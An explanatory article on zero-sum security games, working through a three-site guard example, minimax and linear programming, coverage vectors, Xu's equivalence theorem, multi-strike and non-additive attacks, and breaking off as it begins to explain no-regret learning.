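# Computing worst-case defences with no-regret learning in zero-sum games

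## The defender's problem as a zero-sum game

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest over a set of sites. A defender has too few guards, patrols or sensors to protect every site at once, and an attacker picks where to strike. If whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, the game is zero-sum. In such a game the defender can usually keep the worst-case loss lowest by choosing at random which sites to protect, with well-chosen probabilities. For a small game, a standard optimisation method called linear programming yields those probabilities. For a large one, researchers often use no-regret learning: a computer plays both sides for many rounds, adjusts each side's choices as it goes, and averages the play to approximate the best defence. ("Regret" measures how much better the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight.)

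### Players, strategies and payoffs

An example with three sites is enough to show most of the ideas. Site 1 is worth 6, site 2 is worth 4 and site 3 is worth 1. The defender has one guard, who can protect one site, and the attacker can strike one site. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The attacker gains the worth of the site it strikes if that site is unguarded, and nothing otherwise.

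A *pure strategy* is one definite choice, such as "guard site 1" or "strike site 2". With several guards, a pure strategy for the defender is a whole *feasible defence set*, meaning a set of sites that the defender can protect at the same time. The *payoff matrix* has a row for each of the defender's pure strategies, a column for each of the attacker's, and in each cell the attacker's gain:

| | Strike site 1 | Strike site 2 | Strike site 3 |
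|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard site 1** | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Guard site 2** | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Guard site 3** | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The defender wants the payoff small and the attacker wants it large. One number per cell is enough because the game is zero-sum. Many security games need two because the attacker's gain may differ from the defender's loss. In an example from *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009), the attacker gains 30 from an unopposed attack on a target and the defender loses 20. Other settings fit the zero-sum model well, such as the ticket patrols on a metro described in *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016), where the fine that a fare evader pays is the patrol's reward.

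A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Let p(i) be the probability that the defender plays row i, q(j) the probability that the attacker plays column j, and A(i, j) the matrix entry in row i and column j. The attacker's expected gain is the sum of p(i) A(i, j) q(j) over all rows and columns.

A *best response* is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. At least one best response is always a pure strategy, because a mixture earns an average of what its pure strategies earn, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. So even if the attacker can randomise, the defender can find the worst case for a defence by working out the attacker's gain from each of the three strikes and taking the largest.

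### Fixed and uniform guarding

If the defender always guards site 1, the most valuable, the attacker strikes site 2 and gains 4. Always guarding either of the other sites is worse, since it leaves site 1 open and concedes 6. So 4 is the least the defender can concede without randomising.

Randomising evenly is no better. If the guard spends a third of the time at each site, every site is unguarded two-thirds of the time. A strike on site 1 then gains 6 × 2/3 = 4 on average, compared with about 2.67 for site 2 and about 0.67 for site 3, so the attacker chooses site 1 and again gains 4. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009) raise this objection to what they call the dice-roll approach in *IRIS*, an account of scheduling software for US air marshals. They argue that an intelligent attacker will choose the most valuable target.

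An obvious fix is to guard each site in proportion to its value, with probabilities 6/11, 4/11 and 1/11. The attacker's best target is still site 1, but the expected gain is now 6 × 5/11, or about 2.73. That is a large improvement, and Tsai and colleagues also found that weighting by value works better than uniform guarding. However, they criticise the weights for ignoring how the attacker will react to them. Here, the guard spends one day in eleven at site 3, which no sensible attacker would strike.

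### The best mixture

Set site 3 aside for a moment and let the guard protect site 1 with probability p and site 2 with probability 1 − p. Striking site 1 gains 6(1 − p) on average. Striking site 2 gains 4p, since site 2 is open exactly when the guard is at site 1. If one of these gains is larger than the other, the defender can reduce the attacker's best option by moving some probability towards the more tempting site. The defender can go on doing this until the two gains are equal:

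6(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 0.6.

The guard probabilities are therefore (0.6, 0.4, 0). A strike on site 1 gains 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 on average, a strike on site 2 gains 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and a strike on the undefended site 3 gains 1, so the attacker cannot average more than 2.4.

No other defence can do better, as the attacker's side of the game shows. Suppose the attacker strikes site 1 with probability 0.4 and site 2 with probability 0.6, and never strikes site 3. If the guard is at site 1, the attacker's expected gain is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If the guard is at site 2, it is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. If the guard is at site 3, sites 1 and 2 are both open and the expected gain is 4.8. The attacker can therefore expect to gain at least 2.4 whatever the defender does, so no defence can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

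The attacker hits site 2, the less valuable site, more often because the guard is more often at site 1. An attacker who favoured site 1 would give the defender a reason to guard it even more. When the attacker hits site 1 with probability 0.4 and site 2 with probability 0.6, the defender does equally well guarding either site and so cannot exploit the attack mixture.

Karlin and Peres's textbook *Game Theory, Alive* (2015) describes a technique called domination that justifies leaving out site 3. The attack mixture above earns 2.4 if the guard is at site 1 or 2 and 4.8 if the guard is at site 3, while a strike on site 3 earns only 1 and 0 in those cases. The attacker can therefore drop the column for site 3. Without that column, guarding site 3 is never better for the defender than guarding site 1, so the defender can drop the row for site 3 too. If site 3 were worth 3, a strike on it would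 earn more than the 2.4 available elsewhere, and the defender would have to guard it some of the time.

### The minimax theorem and the equilibrium gap

In the three-site game, the smallest expected loss the defender can guarantee equals the largest expected gain the attacker can guarantee when both can randomise. With pure strategies alone, whoever commits first to a visible choice is at a disadvantage. The defender's best fixed choice concedes 4, while the attacker's best fixed choice guarantees only 0, because a guard who knows the target will stand there.

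John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising removes the disadvantage in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many pure strategies. This is the *minimax theorem*:

min over p of max over q of A(p, q) = max over q of min over p of A(p, q) = v,

where A(p, q) is the attacker's expected gain when the defender plays the mixture p and the attacker plays q. On the left, the defender picks a mixture first and the attacker replies with full knowledge of it. In the middle the order is reversed. The common number v is the *game value*, here 2.4.

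An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Karlin and Peres prove that in a zero-sum game a pair is an equilibrium exactly when both strategies are optimal in the worst-case sense above. A game has only one value, though it may have many optimal strategies. In one of their examples, a bomber drops one bomb on a three-by-three grid where a submarine fills two adjacent squares. The value is 1/4, and the players can reach it with symmetrical or asymmetrical mixtures.

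The *equilibrium gap* is the usual measure of how close a computer's search is to an equilibrium. It is the attacker's best gain against the computed defence minus the defender's least possible loss against the computed attack. For example, the attacker's best gain against uniform guarding is 4. The defender's best response to a uniform attack is to guard site 1, which leaves a loss of (4 + 1)/3, or about 1.67. The gap for this pair of strategies is therefore about 2.33.

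The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at equilibrium. Its two parts also bracket the game value, here 1.67 ≤ 2.4 ≤ 4, so we can check a proposed defence without knowing the value in advance. The gap can overstate how far the defence is from optimal. If we keep the uniform attack but change the guarding to (0.6, 0.4, 0), the defence is optimal, but the gap is still about 0.73 because the attack is not.

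### What the attacker is allowed to know

Real attackers often watch a site before they strike. Game theorists model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader (the defender) commits to a mixed strategy and a follower (the attacker) observes it and then replies. In the zero-sum case, revealing the probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 does not hurt the defender, because the figure of 2.4 is already based on the most damaging strike. More generally, Xu states that the Stackelberg solution and the simultaneous-move equilibrium yield the same payoffs in zero-sum games.

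The benefit of randomising comes from keeping the *draw*, the day's actual assignment, secret. Suppose the attacker learns each morning where the guard has gone. On the 60% of days when the guard is at site 1, the attacker strikes site 2 for 4. On the other 40%, the attacker strikes site 1 for 6. The average loss is 4.8, which is worse for the defender than the 4 lost by leaving the guard at site 1 permanently. Even without spying, an attacker can learn the assignment if the schedule has a pattern. Tsai and colleagues give this as one reason for using software, citing studies in which people randomised poorly.

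The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. On any one day in the example, an attacker who sticks to the two valuable sites causes a loss of 0, 4 or 6. A defender who could not survive a single loss of 6 would want a different objective, and might well prefer the fixed guard.

### The linear program, and why listing fails

Balancing two gains by hand works for tiny games. For any game whose pure strategies can be listed, the defender's problem is a *linear program*, that is, the problem of making a linear expression as small or as large as possible subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities p(i) and a number v that caps the attacker's gain:

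> minimise v
>
> subject to Σᵢ p(i) A(i, j) ≤ v for every attack j,
>
> Σᵢ p(i) = 1, and p(i) ≥ 0 for every defence i.

There is one constraint for each attack. In the three-site game they read

> 6p(2) + 6p(3) ≤ v
>
> 4p(1) + 4p(3) ≤ v
>
> p(1) + p(2) ≤ v

At the solution (0.6, 0.4, 0), the first two constraints hold with equality at v = 2.4. The last constraint, for a strike on site 3, holds with strict inequality.

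The attacker has a mirror-image program: maximise u subject to Σⱼ A(i, j) q(j) ≥ u for every defence i, where the q(j) form a probability distribution. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani, 2024) traces this way of solving games to George Dantzig's work of 1951. The two programs are *duals* of each other, so a general theorem guarantees that the optimal v and u are equal. This equality gives the minimax theorem, and solving the two programs gives the game value.

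Linear programming software handles large problems well, so solving the program is seldom as hard as listing the defender's options. A defender who can protect any k of n sites has n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to do it, and the program must include a probability for each. With three guards and ten sites, there are 120. The developers of a system for assigning canine teams to terminals at Los Angeles International Airport solved the game by listing all of the roughly 800 assignments. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues compared this with a problem with 10 guards and 100 targets, which has 1.7 × 10¹³ assignments. At eight bytes per number, the probabilities alone would fill some 140 terabytes. According to the survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), the defender has more than 10³³ strategies in a model for screening airline passengers.

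Xu concludes that an algorithm for this problem should count as fast if its running time grows moderately with the number of sites, however many defence sets there are. In simple cases, the payoff depends only on whether the struck site has a guard, so the defender can work with a *coverage vector*, the probability of protection at each site. This shortcut is harder to use when rules restrict which sites the defender can protect together. If the attacker has an *attack budget* that allows several strikes at once, the attacker's list of options also becomes very large. Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, study a game of this kind on gas networks and judge the explicit pair of linear programs impractical for realistic instances.

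### Origins

These models descend from a hide-and-seek game that von Neumann published in 1953. *The Hide and Seek Game of von Neumann* (Flood, 1968) sets out the rules. The hider picks a cell in a square array of positive numbers while the seeker picks a row or a column. If the seeker's line contains the cell, the hider loses the number in it, and otherwise loses nothing. Von Neumann showed that the hider can find an optimal mixture by solving an assignment problem, which pairs rows with columns for the best total score. In Flood's small example, the hider uses a cell worth 1 with probability 10/11 and a cell worth 10 with probability 1/11, in inverse proportion to their values. The attacker's 0.4 and 0.6 in the three-site game follow the same inverse rule. Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied a similar contest on a network, motivated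 by drug smuggling in Latin America and the Caribbean. An evader picks a path between two points, and an inspector picks one link to watch, with a known chance of detection on each link. The number of paths can be exponential in the size of the network, but they found optimal strategies quickly with network-flow methods.

Security agencies began to use randomised schedules from such models in 2007. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the system at Los Angeles airport, which police used for roadside checkpoints from August 2007 and for canine patrols from November. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which has to spread its officers over tens of thousands of flights a day, followed in 2009 with IRIS. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) presents the system that the US Coast Guard adopted for its patrols in the port of Boston. Sinha and colleagues list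 New York and Los Angeles among the ports that came after. The Los Angeles airport model was more general than the game in this section, because it allowed for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, and did not require the defender's loss to equal the attacker's gain.

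## Feasible defence sets and the attacker's budget

The guard in the three-site game can stand at any one site, and the attacker can strike any one site. In practice, a patrol boat needs time to cross a harbour, an officer may know only one terminal, and an attacker may have the means to hit several sites at once. The defender's limits largely determine how hard the game is to solve, and the attacker's limits can change which defence is best.

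### Which sets the defender can protect

The *feasible family* is the collection of all feasible defence sets. If the defender has k identical guards who can each go anywhere, the family contains every set of up to k sites. Xu puts the checkpoint schedules at Los Angeles airport in this class. A police force might add limits, such as five sites in all and two in any district. Families like these are *matroids*. In a matroid, the defender can find the most valuable feasible set by starting with the most valuable site and repeatedly adding the next most valuable one, skipping any that would break a rule. The *bases* of the matroid are the feasible sets to which no site can be added without breaking a rule.

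Guards often differ in which sites they can protect. Officers from one station can reach only nearby sites, and some sites need a specialist. A feasible set then comes from a *matching*, which pairs each guard with at most one site from that guard's own list. When guards move, a planner can draw a grid of places and times and link each point to the points a patrol could reach by the next time step. A patrol schedule is a path through this grid and protects the points along it. Xu gives the example of Coast Guard boats protecting the Staten Island ferries.

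Sometimes one resource protects several sites. An air marshal covers a chain of flights, each leaving from the airport where the previous one landed, so a feasible set is the union of the chains that the available marshals can fly. In passenger screening, by contrast, checking one passenger takes several machines, each with a limited capacity.

Budget limits define another kind of feasible family. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, model a defender who chooses which links of a network to monitor, which type of sensor to put on each, and whether to process the readings locally or on a shared server. A configuration is feasible if it stays within limits on spending, server load and the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the network. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…, where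 f₁, f₂ and so on are the false-alarm probabilities of the chosen sensors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the false-alarm limit works like one more budget.

### From defence sets to coverage vectors

Suppose the defender draws the feasible set S with probability p(S). The coverage of site i is the total probability of the sets that contain it:

> x(i) = Σ p(S), summed over the feasible sets S that contain i.

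Let w(i) be the attacker's gain from a successful strike on site i. A strike there succeeds exactly when the day's set leaves out site i, which happens with probability 1 − x(i). The attacker's expected gain, w(i)(1 − x(i)), is called the *exposure* of site i. In the three-site game, the optimal guard probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) give exposures of 2.4, 2.4 and 1.

If the attacker strikes several sites and the gains add up, the expected total is the sum of the exposures of those sites. This holds even if the guards' positions depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. An attacker who randomises strikes site i with some overall probability a(i), and the expected gain becomes

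> Σᵢ a(i) w(i) (1 − x(i)).

*Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) gives a more general formula, in which the attacker also gains something from striking a protected site. Each term is a(i) times a weighted average of the two gains, with weights x(i) and 1 − x(i). In both versions, the expected payoff depends only on the two lists of probabilities. So in the problem with 10 guards and 100 targets, the defender needs only 100 numbers, instead of one for every assignment.

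This simplification works only if the gains are additive and each site is either protected or open. Sites watched by several detectors that each miss some intruders need a more careful treatment.

### Which coverage vectors are achievable

We can write each feasible set as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every protected site. The coverage vectors that the defender can achieve by randomising over feasible sets are exactly the weighted averages of these lists. They form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, and these lists are its corners. With one guard and three sites, the polytope is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

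For k interchangeable guards who are always on duty, the polytope is the set of all vectors of coverage probabilities that each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to k. Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020) prove by induction in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* that every such vector is achievable.

For other families, rules that look correct can allow defences that are impossible to carry out. Suppose that protecting any one of three sites uses up equipment the other two need, so the defender can protect at most one at a time. A planner might write this as three rules: x(1) + x(2) ≤ 1, x(1) + x(3) ≤ 1 and x(2) + x(3) ≤ 1. The vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) satisfies all three, but it would require protecting 1.5 sites on an average day, and no feasible set has more than one. The correct rule is x(1) + x(2) + x(3) ≤ 1. An optimiser that used only the pairwise rules would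 return a defence that nobody could carry out and report a loss that was too low. According to Clanin and Bhattacharya, earlier compact methods could make this kind of error when a single resource covered more than two sites.

### Turning a coverage vector into a daily draw

A coverage vector gives the probability that each site is guarded, but not which sites to guard on a given day. Suppose two guards must cover four sites with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Deciding on each site independently would not work, because on about 4% of days all four sites would need a guard (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04) and only two guards are available.

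A better method lays the probabilities end to end along a line of length 2. Site 1 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.8, site 2 from 0.8 to 1.4, site 3 from 1.4 to 1.8, and site 4 from 1.8 to 2. Each day the defender picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and guards the sites at positions u and u + 1. No stretch is longer than 1, so the two positions always belong to different sites. The result is a mixture of three feasible sets:

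| Random number u | Sites guarded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 1 and 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.2 |

Site 1 appears in the first two rows, for a total of 0.8, and the other totals also come out right.

More complicated families need a general method. The method starts with an achievable vector x and a corner of the smallest face of the polytope that contains x. It follows the line from that corner through x to the point where the line leaves the polytope. Then x is a weighted average of the corner and the exit point, and the exit point lies on a face of lower dimension. The method repeats from the exit point. Each round lowers the dimension by at least one, so with n sites it ends after using at most n + 1 corners, each of which is a feasible set. Xu cites a theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver that such a decomposition can be found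 in polynomial time, given a fast test that checks whether a vector lies in the polytope and returns a violated linear inequality if it does not. For guards who each protect a single site, Clanin and Bhattacharya cite a method based on the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which splits a table of guard-by-site probabilities into definite assignments.

The decomposition is seldom unique, and the choice can matter if information leaks. In the table above, site 4 has a guard only when site 2 does, so an attacker who sees a guard at site 4 knows that sites 1 and 3 are open. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) criticises mixtures of few sets for this reason. It proposes the mixture with the greatest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, among those with the same coverage vector. In the standard model, the attacker sees none of the day's assignment,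 so there is no reason to prefer one of these mixtures to another.

### Xu's equivalence theorem

If an attack strikes site i with probability a(i), protecting that site prevents an expected loss of a(i)w(i). If we treat this as the site's weight, the defender's best response is the feasible set with the largest total weight. Each type of family thus leads to a familiar problem in combinatorial optimisation. For an *NP-hard* problem, no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

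| Limit on the defender | Finding the heaviest feasible set | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any k sites | Take the k largest weights | Fast |
| Quotas that form a matroid | Add sites greedily by weight | Fast |
| Each guard has a list of sites | Weighted matching | Fast |
| Patrols on a grid of places and times | Minimum-cost flow | Fast |
| Each resource covers up to two sites | Weighted coverage by pairs | Fast |
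| Each resource covers three or more sites | Weighted coverage | NP-hard |
| Total cost limit | Knapsack problem | NP-hard |
| Several tools needed for each passenger | Packing problem | NP-hard |

Xu proved that, for any fixed feasible family, the zero-sum games with one strike can be solved for all payoffs in time polynomial in the number of sites if and only if the heaviest feasible set can be found in polynomial time for all non-negative weights.

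One direction starts from the attacker's linear program. The attacker chooses probabilities a(i) and a number c to

> maximise Σᵢ a(i) w(i) − c
>
> subject to Σ a(i) w(i) ≤ c for every feasible set S, summing over the sites in S,

where the a(i) also have to be non-negative and sum to 1. The first sum is what the attacker would gain with no guards present, and c is the most that any feasible set can save. In the three-site game, the attack (0.4, 0.6, 0) would gain 4.8 without a guard, and the guard can save at most 2.4, which leaves 2.4.

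This program has only n + 1 unknowns but may have too many constraints to list. The *ellipsoid method* can solve it without such a list. It proposes values for the unknowns and needs a subroutine that either confirms that all the constraints hold or returns one that fails. A best-response oracle can serve as this subroutine by finding the heaviest set for the proposed attack. If that set weighs at most c, so does every other set. Otherwise, its constraint is violated. By duality, the same computation yields the defender's mixture, and some optimal mixture uses at most n + 1 sets.

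The other direction is more surprising, because solving a game seems easier than optimising arbitrary weights. A game solver only has to find the defence whose weakest point is strongest. Xu uses games to test which coverage vectors are achievable. For a vector x with positive entries, the test is a game in which a strike on site i gives the attacker a payoff of 0 if the site is open and −1/x(i) if it is protected. If the defender plays some achievable coverage y, a strike on site i has an expected payoff of −y(i)/x(i). The defender can keep this payoff at or below −1 at every site exactly when some achievable y is at least as large as x everywhere, so the game value shows whether such a y exists.

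For example, one guard cannot provide coverage of (1/2, 1/3, 1/3), because these probabilities sum to 7/6. The game value also shows this. The penalties are 2, 3 and 3, and the guard's best plan keeps y(i)/x(i) equal across the sites, which gives y = (3/7, 2/7, 2/7) and a game value of −6/7. Since −6/7 is greater than −1, the requested coverage is not feasible.

A known theorem then converts a fast membership test into a fast method for optimising any linear function over the polytope. The game tests membership in a slightly larger region, which includes every vector below an achievable one. Xu shows that this does not change the maximum when the weights are non-negative. A tiny bonus for each protected site ensures that the final answer is a feasible set rather than just part of one.

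The theorem settled some open questions, such as whether solving one zero-sum model of patrols in space and time is NP-hard. Researchers already knew that finding a best response in that model was NP-hard, and the theorem implies that solving the game is too. However, the theorem applies to a family of games with all possible payoffs, so particular games can still be easy. Xu's example is a network in which every pair of nodes has a link, the links are targets of equal value, and a guard at a node protects all the links that meet there. Finding the heaviest coverage for arbitrary link weights is NP-hard, but the defender can solve this game by choosing the guarded nodes uniformly at random, because the game is symmetric.

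The proof requires exact best responses, and the ellipsoid method is mainly a theoretical tool. For practical use, Xu suggests column generation, which adds defence sets to a linear program as needed. Learning algorithms that update coverage probabilities directly are another option.

### An attacker with several strikes

An attacker with a budget of r strikes may have many sets of sites to choose from: about 75 million with five strikes and 100 sites. If payoffs are additive, though, the attacker can easily find a best response to a coverage vector by computing the exposure of every site and striking the r sites where it is largest. The defender therefore minimises the sum of the r largest exposures. One early version of this model, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), lets each side assign its resources to any sites and counts several strikes on the same site as one.

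Giving the attacker a second strike changes the best defence in the three-site game. Guarding site 3 is still not worthwhile, as the attacker's side of the calculation will confirm, so the guard protects site 1 with probability p and site 2 with probability 1 − p. The exposures of sites 1, 2 and 3 are then 6(1 − p), 4p and 1. At the one-strike solution, p = 0.6, the attacker strikes sites 1 and 2 and gains 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8.

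As long as sites 1 and 2 remain the most exposed, the attacker strikes both and gains

6(1 − p) + 4p = 6 − 2p.

The attacker can now take both exposures, so there is no longer any point in balancing them. Moving the guard from site 2 towards site 1 reduces the exposure of site 1 by 6 for every 4 it adds at site 2. This lowers the attacker's gain until the exposure of site 1 drops to 1, the same as site 3. Beyond that point the attacker prefers sites 2 and 3, and the gain, 4p + 1, rises with p. The best choice therefore satisfies 6(1 − p) = 1, so p = 5/6. The guard probabilities are (5/6, 1/6, 0), and the attacker gains 10/3 + 1 = 13/3, or about 4.33.

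| Guard probabilities | Exposures of sites 1, 2 and 3 | Loss to one strike | Loss to two strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 2.4, 2.4, 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| (5/6, 1/6, 0) | 1, 3.33, 1 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

To check that no defence does better, suppose the attacker hits the three sites with probabilities (2/3, 1, 1/3). These sum to 2, the number of strikes, and the attacker can achieve them by striking sites 1 and 2 together with probability 2/3 and sites 2 and 3 together with probability 1/3. Without a guard, the expected gain would be 6 × 2/3 + 4 + 1/3 = 25/3. A guard reduces this by 4 at site 1 or site 2, but by only 1/3 at site 3. The attacker therefore gains at least 25/3 − 4 = 13/3 wherever the guard stands, which matches the defender's guarantee.

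Site 2 is now much more exposed than site 1 and the attacker always hits it, but the defender should leave it that way. Moving the guard there would increase the loss at site 1 by more than it reduced the loss at site 2. With three strikes the attacker hits everything, so the guard should stay at site 1, leaving a loss of 5. The table shows that preparing for two strikes adds substantially to the loss if only one comes, which is a problem for a defender who does not know the attacker's budget.

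Emadi and Bhattacharya show that optimal coverage in zero-sum games of this kind takes one of two forms. Either all the guarded sites have the same exposure, or one has a higher exposure and the others share an exposure equal to the full value of some unguarded site. The two-strike example has the second form: site 2 has the higher exposure, and site 1's exposure equals the value of the unguarded site 3. Their closed formula also gives 13/3. They use this structure to find the game value in time proportional to the number of sites. The first polynomial-time algorithm for several strikes, which Clanin and Bhattacharya credit to Korzhyk and colleagues in 2011, took time proportional to the square of that number. It started with no defensive resources and increased them step by step.

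For other feasible families, the defender can put the sum of the r largest exposures into a linear program without listing the attacks. Choose any threshold t. The r largest exposures can sum to at most r × t plus the total amount by which individual exposures exceed t, and the two are equal when t is the r-th largest exposure. The defender can therefore solve

> minimise r t + Σᵢ s(i)
>
> subject to s(i) ≥ w(i)(1 − x(i)) − t and s(i) ≥ 0 for every site i,

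with x restricted to achievable coverage vectors. For the optimal guard in the two-strike example, t = 1 gives 2 × 1 + 7/3 = 13/3.

Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, show that Xu's equivalence still holds with additive payoffs and any limit on the number of strikes: finding the defender's equilibrium strategy is equivalent to optimising a linear function over the feasible family. Their printed formulas require the attack probabilities to be non-negative and to sum to at most the number of strikes, but omit the requirement that each site's probability be at most 1. Anyone using the formulas should restore this requirement, because without it the attacker could collect the value of one site twice, and the two-strike example would have a value of 4.8 instead of 13/3.

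### Strikes with different costs

Some sites are harder to attack than others, so let each strike use a fixed amount of the attacker's budget. The attacker can choose any set of sites that stays within the budget. Finding the best response is now a *knapsack problem*, which means choosing the items with the greatest total value that fit within a limit on total weight. Each item is a site, its value is the site's exposure, and its weight is the amount of budget needed to strike it.

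Suppose that strikes on sites 1, 2 and 3 cost 3, 2 and 1, and that the attacker's budget is 3. The attacker can afford either site 1 alone or sites 2 and 3 together. If the guard probabilities are (0.55, 0.45, 0), the exposures are 2.7, 2.2 and 1. Taking the most exposed site first would use up the whole budget on site 1 for a gain of 2.7, whereas sites 2 and 3 together yield 3.2. The defender's best plan makes the two options equal:

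6(1 − p) = 4p + 1, so p = 1/2.

The value of this game is 3. An attacker who strikes site 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise strikes both sites 2 and 3, gains at least 3 on average wherever the guard stands. If the guard kept the plan for a single strike, (0.6, 0.4, 0), they would concede 3.4, so a small change in the attacker's options can change the best defence.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, so even computing the worst-case loss of a given defence can be difficult. It is manageable when costs are small whole numbers. A computer can then build a table of the best gain for each amount of spending from 0 up to the budget, first using only site 1, then sites 1 and 2, and so on. The work is proportional to the number of sites times the budget, so the method becomes slow when the costs and the budget are very large numbers.

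Goohs, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations*, apply this idea to hacking contests. The defender has a budget for patching vulnerabilities and the attacker has one for exploiting them, so each side faces a knapsack problem. An exploit fails if its target is patched. The algorithm finds a best response to a fixed plan by adjusting the value of each item to reflect the opponent's choices and solving the resulting knapsack problem. If the two sides keep best-responding to each other's latest plan, the sequence must eventually repeat, because there are finitely many plans. Goohs and colleagues look for a mixed equilibrium among the plans that appear in the sequence. This mixture may not be an equilibrium of the full game, because one side might have a better plan that never appeared.

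### When losses do not add up

Coverage vectors are not enough when the damage from one strike depends on what else the attacker has hit. Wang and Shroff illustrate this with a network of 20 nodes. They score a network by squaring the number of nodes in each connected part and adding the results, so the intact network scores 20² = 400. Removing node 1 leaves the other 19 connected and lowers the score by 39, to 361. Removing only node 2 also lowers it by 39. Removing both lowers it by 238, about three times the sum of the separate losses. The remaining score of 162 is what two separate parts of nine nodes each would give. Removing node 3 or node 4 alone lowers the score by 75, while removing both lowers it by 142, slightly less than the sum.

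In the example, both sides mainly choose between two pairs of nodes, 1 and 2 or 3 and 4. If the defender assumes that losses add up, the pairs are worth 78 and 150. Let p be the probability of protecting nodes 1 and 2. The attacker gains equally from either pair when 78(1 − p) = 150p, so p is about 0.34, and the defender protects nodes 3 and 4 with probability 0.66. With the true values, the equation is 238(1 − p) = 142p, so p rises to about 0.63 and the defender's priorities are reversed. The first defence has an expected loss of about 157 if nodes 1 and 2 are attacked, while the second limits the expected loss to about 89.

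In this example the error is in the payoffs, but when losses interact, the coverage vector also doesn't determine the average loss. Suppose the defender covers nodes 1 and 2 half the time each, so the coverage vector is (1/2, 1/2), and the attacker strikes both. If the defender always covers the two nodes on the same days, the attacker destroys both on the other days, and the average loss is 119. If the defender alternates between them, the attacker destroys one each day, and the average loss is 39.

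Wang and Shroff solve this by splitting the value of a set into contributions from the sites and groups of sites within it. Nodes 1 and 2 contribute 39 each, and the pair contributes an extra 238 − 39 − 39 = 160. For nodes 3 and 4 the extra contribution is −8. To find the expected loss from an attack, multiply each group's contribution by the probability that all its members are unprotected, then sum over the groups within the attack. The defender must therefore track these joint probabilities as well as the coverage of single sites. If the attacker can strike at most c sites, only groups of up to c sites matter, and for a fixed c their number grows polynomially with n.

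For zero-sum games with such payoffs, Wang and Shroff state an equivalence theorem like Xu's. The defender can compute an equilibrium strategy in polynomial time if and only if a polynomial-time algorithm exists for optimising, over the feasible family, certain functions that assign weights to groups of sites as well as to single sites. Unlike their result for additive payoffs, this theorem requires the strike limit c to be a constant that does not grow with the network.

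The argument that an optimiser can be used to solve the game, which is the more useful direction for building algorithms, follows the same pattern as Xu's proof. The argument for the reverse direction is less convincing because it assumes that a game solver can optimise any linear function over the feasible region of the compact linear program, when the solver only minimises the attacker's gain. Xu's proof closes this gap.

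The optimisation problem is also much harder than in the additive case. With two strikes it already involves products of pairs of yes-or-no variables, and Wang and Shroff note that such problems are NP-hard in general. They list exceptions, including tree-shaped networks and sparse networks whose connected parts are very small. In those cases the defender has no fixed limit on resources and may protect any set of sites, but each protected site has a cost.

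Attacks along a route raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an intruder must cross two links, and the defender watches each half the time with a perfect sensor. The defender catches the intruder every time by alternating between the links, but only half the time by watching both on the same days. Lin and colleagues find that the best route against a known configuration is easy to compute by solving a shortest-path problem. If the defender randomises and hides the day's configuration, the sensors on different links are no longer independent from the attacker's point of view. In general, no single set of link weights can then represent the risk of every route, and Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's exact best response is NP-hard.

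Some route problems can still be described by coverage alone. *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (2022) concerns when a defender can meet a required detection probability on every route with a given coverage of each link. The coverage of the links on each route must add up to at least the route's required probability. In certain systems this condition is also sufficient, so the defender can plan with one number per link. *Decomposing Probability Marginals Beyond Affine Requirements* (2023) traces the approach to a security game studied by Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, and lists uses outside security, including auctions and school choice. The method fixes only how often the defender watches each link, so the number of links watched can vary from day to day. A defender with a fixed number of sensors would need an extra condition.

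## How no-regret learning approximates the game value

A best-response oracle finds the best defence against one given attack, but that defence is usually poor against other attacks. For example, the best reply to a strike on site 1 is to guard site 1, which leaves site 2 open. No-regret learning combines many such replies into a good randomised defence. This works because simple learning rules keep regret small against any opponent, and when both players have small regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium.

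### Measuring regret

Let pₜ be the defender's mixture in round t and qₜ the attacker's, and suppose they play T rounds. The regrets of the two sides are

> R(attacker) = maxⱼ Σₜ A(pₜ, j) − Σₜ A(pₜ, qₜ)
>
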